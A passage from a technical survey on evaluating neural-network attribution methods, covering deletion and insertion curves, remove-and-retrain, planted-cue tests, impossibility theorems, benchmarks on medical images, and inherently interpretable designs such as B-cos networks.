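Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all. A method whose heatmaps change more is not necessarily better. An edge detector and a noise map are useful controls, because the edge detector should fail the test and the noise map will pass it without explaining anything.

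### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests check whether the highest-ranked features affect the model's score. A deletion test starts with the full input, removes features from highest to lowest attribution, and plots the score after each step. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and adds the features in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, scaled to equal the average score across the steps. A good ranking should give a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion.

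Consider a model with four features, each equal to 1 in the input and 0 when removed:

$$f=6\max(x_1,x_2)+3x_3+x_4$$

The full score is 10. The first two features are duplicates, so either one alone is enough to contribute 6.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ | 10, 10, 4, 1, 0 | 5.0 | 0, 6, 6, 9, 10 | 6.5 |
| $x_1,x_3,x_4,x_2$ | 10, 10, 7, 6, 0 | 7.0 | 0, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 7.5 |
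| $x_4,x_3,x_2,x_1$ | 10, 9, 6, 6, 0 | 6.5 | 0, 1, 4, 10, 10 | 5.0 |

The second ranking is the best of the three on insertion and the worst on deletion. A ranking does better on insertion if it leaves one duplicate until last, because adding it changes nothing once the other is present. It does better on deletion if it places both duplicates early, because the score does not fall until both are gone. Studies should therefore report both curves.

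Neither curve uses the sizes of the attributions. Attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the same curves as attributions of 100, 3, 2 and 1.

A more serious problem with tests that remove pixels is that the score may fall because the altered image looks unnatural, not because the removed pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests for this reason. Comparing the result with random removal helps, but does not solve the problem. Removing the pixels highlighted by a noisy heatmap leaves holes scattered across the image, while removing those highlighted by Grad-CAM leaves one compact hole, and the network may react differently to the two kinds of damage.

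### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) so that the network would be familiar with altered images. The test has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top half, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
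4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, and compare the two accuracies.

If a heatmap marks the important pixels, removing those pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Many popular methods failed this test, including plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which did no better than random removal. The methods that did better included VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and this version squares the gradients before averaging them.

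*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports a better result for two methods that train a separate network to produce masks. The new classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as the masks removed more pixels.

ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information for a new network, but the original network may have used different information. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest. If that feature is removed, however, the new network can learn the same thing from the second, so accuracy does not fall and the correct attribution scores poorly.

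The opposite error is possible too. If the removed region has the outline of a cat, the new network can recognise the cat from the shape of the hole. The test also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new network for every fraction of pixels removed.

### Planted features and human-drawn boxes

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the network must use. Bastings and colleagues did this for text classifiers, and Sarpong and Commey recommend the procedure for finding faults in models. Researchers insert a chosen word into training examples of one class, so that the word alone predicts the label. After training, they confirm that adding the word to new texts changes the prediction. They then check whether the attribution method ranks the word near the top.

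It is essential to confirm that the network uses the planted word, because it may ignore the word if the rest of the text already reveals the class. Yona and Greenfeld apply the same principle by adding shapes to digits. The Grad-CAM test does the reverse, using a network that receives no input from one strip of the image, so that strip cannot affect the output.

These tests come closest to providing a known correct answer, but only for the planted feature. A planted word is usually simple and has a strong effect. A method that finds it may still miss a faint texture spread across a medical scan, or a combination of features that matter only together.

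Human-drawn boxes record what a person considers relevant, which may not be what the model uses, so overlap with a box doesn't show that a heatmap is correct. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with a box around the train. A wrong heatmap can also overlap well. Suppose a classifier detects serious illness from a watermark that one hospital's scanner adds to its X-rays. A heatmap that wrongly highlights the lung would match a radiologist's box and hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

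An explanation's agreement with bounding boxes is useful evidence only if a separate test shows that the network relies on the object. The same applies to text, where Sarpong and Commey note that methods that score well on removal tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence.

### What attributions cannot reveal about changes to the input

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Researchers who studied clinical trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

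- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

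Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling as a feature increases. For any rule that relies only on the attributions, the rate of correctly detecting one behaviour plus the rate of correctly detecting the other is at most 1 in the worst case over all the models allowed, the same total as tossing a coin.

Three models with a single feature show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1)-f(0)$:

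| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(3x,\,2-x)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\max(x,\,\tfrac12)$ | ½ | 1 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but a small increase in $x$ raises one score and lowers the other. The first and third behave identically near the input but have different attributions. The attribution depends on the model's behavior along the whole path from the baseline to the input, while the question concerns only its behavior near the input.

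The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It gives the correct answer to this question for a small enough change, but for larger changes it can fail for the reasons described earlier.

The theorem describes the worst case, but errors can also be common among simple models. One example is $ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the attributions averaged over baselines of −0.8 and 0.8. The attribution is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of 31% of the models.

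Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and to identify features whose changes had an unusually large effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, which rarely affects a network's output much, so they do not show how well a heatmap identifies larger regions.

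The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties and that methods must therefore disagree.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the practical question first and then testing it directly. For example, raising an applicant's income and rerunning the model shows whether a higher income would help, and altering a watermark shows whether a classifier depends on it. They calculate that if the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so direct testing works best for specific questions, which a heatmap can still help identify.

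### A benchmark on medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, including CT scans, eye scans, microscope slides, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. The networks were ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers used only images the network had classified correctly.

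One study ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was among the worst methods on ViT-Base, so its good result on ResNet-50 did not carry over to that architecture.

The supplementary tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* give the underlying scores. These are for ResNet-50, on ImageNet and two of the medical datasets:

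| Method | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | CT scans: insertion | CT scans: deletion | Tissue slides: insertion | Tissue slides: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.435 | 0.289 | 0.362 | 0.356 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.415 | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.330 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.533 | 0.193 | 0.374 | 0.346 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.410 | 0.308 | 0.343 | 0.370 |
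| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.316 | 0.216 | 0.326 | 0.306 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.407 | 0.177 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Random-direction control | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.407 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.355 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score, behind even the control, which integrates gradients along random directions. The deletion score is probably poor because removing scattered pixels disrupts the network faster than removing one compact region, whichever pixels matter. On the CT scans, Grad-CAM had the worst insertion score. On the tissue slides, the control scored nearly the same as Integrated Gradients. The control also had a better average rank over all six measures, at 4.33 against 6.83 for Integrated Gradients.

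The breast ultrasound results show how a removal test can fail. Six of the 11 methods had deletion scores above 0.9, so the network stayed confident on average as its input was removed. The network probably gives the same answer for a nearly blank image, in which case deletion cannot identify the important pixels.

Two of the other measures were infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity adds random noise $e$ to the input and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the attributions $\phi$ predict:

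$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(e^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-e))\big)^2\Big]$$

Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, infidelity ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, while sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.773. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that methods differ mainly in stability.

The way they measured infidelity may explain part of this result. They rescaled every heatmap to between 0 and 1 before scoring it, which removes the signs and units that the formula needs. The formula also favours plain gradients. In the linear model with weights of 3 and 1, adding noise $e_1$ and $e_2$ to the inputs changes the score by $3e_1+e_2$, which the gradient predicts perfectly but the correct Integrated Gradients attributions of 6 and 4 do not. Stability alone is weak evidence, since an edge detector can be stable without using the model.

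The average ranks need particular caution. Two of the six measures, which track confidence and correct classification as regions of a blurred image are restored, have identical values in the supplementary tables, so the average ranks count the same result twice. On two medical datasets, ResNet-50 put every image in the same class, and both measures were 0.5 for every method.

The main table also disagrees with the supplement. For breast ultrasound on ResNet-50, the main table ranks the plain gradient first, with an average of 3.83, but the supplement gives it 5.50 and ranks occlusion first. The individual scores support the conclusion that results vary between networks and image types, but the recommendations for each medical field are not reliable enough to follow without further tests.

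### A short reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study using attributions should report. Combined with the tests above, they reduce to eight:

1. **Question.** State the decision or claim that the explanation should support, and the result of testing it directly.
2. **Target.** Name the model, the target score and the unit of attribution, such as pixels, patches or words.
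3. **Method.** Give the baseline, path and number of steps, or the layer, activation and relevance rules.
4. **Display.** Say whether the heatmap keeps signs, and describe any clipping, smoothing or rescaling.
5. **Numerical error.** Report the completeness error where it applies, and the variation between random seeds.
6. **Randomisation.** List the layers randomised, the similarity measure, and the results for the controls.
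7. **Removal and stability.** Give both deletion and insertion scores, the replacement value, the result for a random ranking, and at least one measure of stability.
8. **Known weaknesses.** Name the failures that could affect this case, such as correlated features or a network that stays confident on blank images.

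## When to choose a method tailored to the model

A model-specific method can produce a detailed heatmap in one or a few passes through a network. However, the user needs the model's weights and software that fits its architecture, and the results are harder to compare between networks. The choice depends on how many explanations the user needs and what they are for.

### Computation for one image

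A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Methods that remove parts of the image also need one run on the original, and the table does not count that run.

| Method | Runs of the network | Detail of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Grid of 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 forward and backward | Every pixel |
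| Removing each patch | 196 forward | 14 × 14 patches |
| LIME, default setting | 1,000 forward | Segments of similar pixels |
| KernelSHAP on 196 patches, default setting | 2,440 forward | 14 × 14 patches |
| Removing each pixel | 50,176 forward | Every pixel |

The defaults come from the standard software for each method. KernelSHAP's default is 2,048 runs plus two for each feature. Users can choose fewer, but without further assumptions, determining 196 coefficients and an intercept takes at least 197 runs.

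Gradients save the most computation when the explanation covers single pixels, but for patches the saving can disappear. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so Integrated Gradients with 65 steps takes about as much computation as removing each of 196 patches in turn. Someone who needs only a coarse map of one photograph may gain little from gradients. For an audit of 10,000 photographs, however, Grad-CAM needs 10,000 forward and partial backward passes, while KernelSHAP needs 24.4 million forward passes.

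Memory can also matter, because a backward pass needs activations stored from the forward pass. In a test on ViT-B/16, *Always Keep Your Promises* reports that Integrated Gradients used more than 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2.1 GB for gradient times input. The software probably processed many steps at once, and smaller batches would use less.

### Two faults that heatmaps exposed

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women.

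The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the example heatmaps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. But the paper reports the 90% for "a more balanced test set", so the accuracies before and after retraining may have been measured on different images.

Counting men and women would have revealed the imbalance, but not whether the network used it. For one nurse, both versions of the network gave the right answer, and only the heatmap showed that the first version relied on the face. Covering faces with a grey square could have provided similar evidence without gradients, but with Grad-CAM the researchers didn't have to guess what to cover.

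Sundararajan and colleagues found the second fault in a chemistry network, where differently bonded atoms received identical attributions. Here too, removing the features of one atom at a time could have shown the pattern, because the atoms contributed identically to the output, but finding the cause required studying the architecture.

Gradients have a clearer advantage when the evidence is very fine-grained. Sundararajan and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels around lesions and were negative inside the lesions and positive at their edges, a pattern that removing large patches could not show.

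The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion, but the negative attributions could also mean that it detects dark spots. With a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening a pixel from black lowered the score on average.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In both cases, the researchers could recognise the fault once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps also help people who don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

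They then confirmed that each network relied on its cue. When they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to another class, the prediction had to change to the planted class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

The table gives structural similarity scores for the hand X-rays with the tag, where 1 means identical. The first two columns compare each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The last compares the two networks' heatmaps for X-rays without a tag.

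| Method | Tag present, network relies on it | Tag present, network ignores it | Tag absent, similarity between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods could highlight the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it, so a user could wrongly conclude that the network relied on the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the cue.

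The last column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a user who had only untagged images. Yet by their own guide, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two networks. But a user normally has only one network and cannot make this comparison, and two normal networks might also differ this much if trained from different random weights.

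The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some knew about possible spurious cues. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants knew about the cues. The heatmaps may have made people more doubtful, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. With SmoothGrad, the normal classifier got a median of 4 in both groups, only one point higher than the faulty one.

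Only one group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. Those participants knew about the cues and saw results from TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on concepts the user names. The study did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, so it does not show that model-agnostic methods would do better.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain the evidence even when people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on the heatmaps of 140 networks to distinguish faulty from normal, and tested it on the other 60. It was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for added noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

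The classifier trained on networks with the same cue, an advantage no auditor would have. Cardozo and colleagues therefore show that the information is present, but not how to find it when nobody knows the cue.

Newer audits look for patterns across many heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that inspecting heatmaps one by one assumes that people can see the cue the network uses. But a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray even when people cannot see the relevant features. The paper's method, OSCAR, correlates attribution patterns to find regions linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex.

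*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses cues that change position or appear only in some images, which a summary of all the heatmaps can hide. It also uses known sensitive attributes, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the cue looks like but still has to name the attribute it might be linked to.

### Comparisons with LIME and SHAP

LIME has also exposed shortcuts. In a well-known example that Adebayo and colleagues cite, it showed that an image classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

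Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME can miss a feature where the score is flat. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, suppose LIME samples only values between 1.5 and 2.5. Every output is 1, so the fitted line has a slope of zero and $x$ gets no credit. This objection applies to versions of LIME that make small changes to the input. The usual image version makes much larger changes by replacing whole segments, but the user must choose a replacement colour, which is much like choosing a baseline.

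*A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (Devireddy, 2025) compared LIME and SHAP with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on ResNet50. LIME and SHAP tended to highlight an animal's whole body, while Grad-CAM tended to highlight the head or face, and guided backpropagation the texture of fur and feathers.

Devireddy used only seven images, judged the heatmaps by eye, and called the model-specific methods faster without giving timings. Devireddy also took some heatmaps as confirmation of what the network uses, without testing this. For example, sharp outlines from guided backpropagation are weak evidence that ResNet50 recognises a ladybird by its contour, because the method can resemble an edge detector. When LIME and SHAP highlighted the background, the cause could have been a bias in the network or an error in the explanation.

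Larger studies do not show that either group is generally more accurate. In the medical-image benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, the best method varied by network. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both performed near chance, which fits the impossibility theorem in the same paper. A method's accuracy depends more on what it measures than on whether it uses the network's internals.

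### What fitting a method to one model costs

The first drawback of model-specific methods is that they need access to the model's gradients or activations. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text or scores. A user could run Integrated Gradients on a similar open model instead, but the result would explain the open model rather than the commercial one.

Results are also hard to compare between architectures. A Grad-CAM heatmap has 14 by 14 cells on VGG-16 and 7 by 7 on a standard ResNet, and software usually rescales each one to its own maximum. One heatmap may look more concentrated because of its grid. Removing the same patches from both models' inputs and filling them in the same way gives a fairer comparison.

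Even then, some networks give more extreme probabilities than others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) rescaled each insertion and deletion curve by its own minimum and maximum before comparing curves from different networks.

Relevance propagation also requires maintaining code. *Always Keep Your Promises* reports that LXT, the software for AttnLRP, needs a modified copy of each supported model. The paper lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. A new design needs another copy, even if it only rearranges familiar operations.

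### Relevance rules for basic operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP in December 2025. The method attaches relevance rules to basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. It follows the graph of operations that software records for backpropagation, so it needs no new code for any architecture built from supported operations.

The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. For $c=a+b$, both slopes are 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so the software does not keep those values. A relevance rule needs them to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP handles this in four steps:

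1. At the addition, it creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, for the missing values.
2. It continues backwards until it reaches operations that did store usable values.
3. From there, it recomputes $a$ and $b$ by running the intervening operations forwards.
4. It divides the relevance at the addition and applies the postponed rules below it.

The paper's addition rule splits relevance between the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the two terms are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, they receive 3 and 1. The basic LRP rule would give them 6 and −2, so the absolute version hides that the second term lowered the sum.

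DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes (99.92%) in 15 architectures, including convolutional networks, language models, audio models and Mamba, which does not use attention. The other 25 nodes involved only two operations. This coverage shows that a rule exists for nearly every node, but not that the resulting attributions are faithful.

The paper tested faithfulness on four models. For images, it measured the deletion gap, where larger is better. On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP's software on the transformer but slower than Zennit on VGG16, and it used more memory than either.

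The other two models answered questions by picking out the answer in a passage. The highest-ranked token fell inside the model's chosen answer in 97% of cases for one model and 99% for the other. This is an easy test because such a model typically scores each position from that token's own final vector, and residual connections carry relevance directly back to the same token.

DynamicLRP reduces the programming needed, but users still have to choose the rules. For ViT-B/16, the researchers set the gamma rule's constant to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, and sent no relevance through the softmax. Different choices would give different heatmaps, so a new architecture needs its own tests.

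### Networks designed to be explained

Another approach is to change the network so that its score divides more naturally among parts of the input. CAM requires such a change, and in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, rebuilding VGG-16 for CAM lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points. B-cos networks and patch-separable transformers alter the network more than CAM does.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the linear operation in each unit with

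$$f(x;w)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x,$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x,w)$ measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With $B=1$, the unit is linear. Larger values of $B$ reduce the output when the two directions differ.

For an input of (3, 4) and $B=2$, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the largest possible. Weights of (1, 0) give a cosine of 0.6, which reduces the output from the dot product of 3 to 1.8. Training for high scores therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the input, which makes them easier to recognise in a heatmap.

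B-cos units have no biases, so for each input the network reduces to a single matrix $W(x)$ and its output is exactly $W(x)x$. Multiplying each input value by its entry in that matrix gives contributions that add up to the score. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that this sum is incomplete for transformers, because the position vectors also contribute. B-cos networks receive each colour value $r$ together with $1-r$, so that black pixels can contribute.

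Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not predict the effect of removing a feature. With weights of (1, 0), the contributions of the input (3, 4) are 1.8 and 0. But setting the second value to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second value lowered the output by 1.2 but got no attribution, because $W(x)$ treats the cosine as fixed. CP-LRP has a similar limitation, since it treats attention weights as fixed.

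For convolutional networks, the loss of accuracy can be small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the accuracy of one B-cos design fell from 93.8% with $B=1.25$ to 93.2% with $B=2$ and 92.4% with $B=2.5$, but higher values of $B$ made the explanations better at locating objects. On ImageNet, *B-cos Networks* reports mostly minor losses, such as 1.1 percentage points, and a B-cos VGG-11 that was more accurate than the ordinary version.

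The losses are larger for transformers. Jeanneret and colleagues designed the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which prevents patch tokens from exchanging information through attention. The class token collects a weighted sum from the patches and skips the feed-forward layers, so the final score is a sum of patch contributions. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with DeiT and DeiT3 as ordinary transformers:

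| Network | Base size | Small size |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| DeiT | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| HiT | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| B-cos | 74.4% | 69.2% |

The networks were not all trained the same way, so the design may not explain the whole difference. HiT trained for 600 rounds and might have improved with more, while the protocol for B-cos transformers used 90. But preventing patches from sharing information clearly lowers accuracy. When the researchers let neighbouring patches mix through convolutions, the accuracy of one small version rose from 65.6% to 75.9%, and the patches' contributions were no longer separate.

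HiT's heatmaps scored 0.57 on an ImageNet insertion test, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for an adapted rollout on the same network. However, a patch's contribution in HiT differs from the effect of removing that patch. Suppose two patches have values of 2 and 5 and attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so they contribute 1.2 and 2.0. If the second patch is removed, softmax gives the first a weight of 1, and the total falls from 3.2 to 2, a drop of 1.2 rather than the 2.0 that the patch contributed.

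A B-cos network no longer has to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts a trained network by removing its biases, raising $B$ from 1 to 2 and continuing training. This reached the same accuracy as training a B-cos network from scratch, but 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. The explanations apply only to the converted network, so they cannot account for decisions the original has already made.

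The benefits vary by task. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) links parts of a generated picture to words in the prompt, but reports poorer image generation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the design to networks that process graphs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that the weights of ordinary trained networks already align meaningfully with their inputs, and that a modified backward pass can reveal this alignment. If so, someone who mainly wants a readable heatmap may not need to rebuild the network.

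### Choosing by access, architecture and question

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) found the same pattern in research on image heatmaps, attention weights and explanations for graph networks. Each method first looked convincing in simple demonstrations. Later tests cast doubt on it, and then researchers disagreed about the tests. The paper concludes that none of these methods is reliable for every task, so the choice of method should start from the question to be answered. The table gives a starting point for each case and a check to run on the model being explained.

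| Access | Architecture | Question | Start with | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Any | Which regions or words matter? | Removing patches or words; LIME or KernelSHAP for combinations | Repeat with another replacement and random seed |
| Scores only | Any | Does a suspected cue change the output? | Adding and removing the cue | Make the same change without the cue |
| Scores from several models | Different designs | Do the models rely on the same regions? | Removing the same patches from each | Rescale for differences in confidence |
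| Weights | Convolutional | Roughly where is the evidence? | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | Compare with HiResCAM; cover the region |
| Weights | Any differentiable model | How do features explain the difference from a reference? | Integrated Gradients | Use several baselines; check completeness |
| Weights | Vision transformer | Roughly where is the evidence? | Grad-CAM with softmax attention; VarGrad with linear attention | Try another layer; remove patches |
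| Weights | Language model | Which tokens led to this output? | AttnLRP and CP-LRP | Mask the highest-ranked tokens together |
| Weights | Language model | Which internal parts matter? | Integrated or Expected Gradients on activations | Swap the highest-ranked parts exactly |
| Weights and many labelled images | Any | Is there an unknown shortcut? | Comparing heatmaps and errors across groups | Change the suspected cue directly |
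| Permission to retrain | Convolutional or transformer | Can the score divide exactly among the inputs? | B-cos, or HiT for patches | Measure the accuracy lost; test removal separately |
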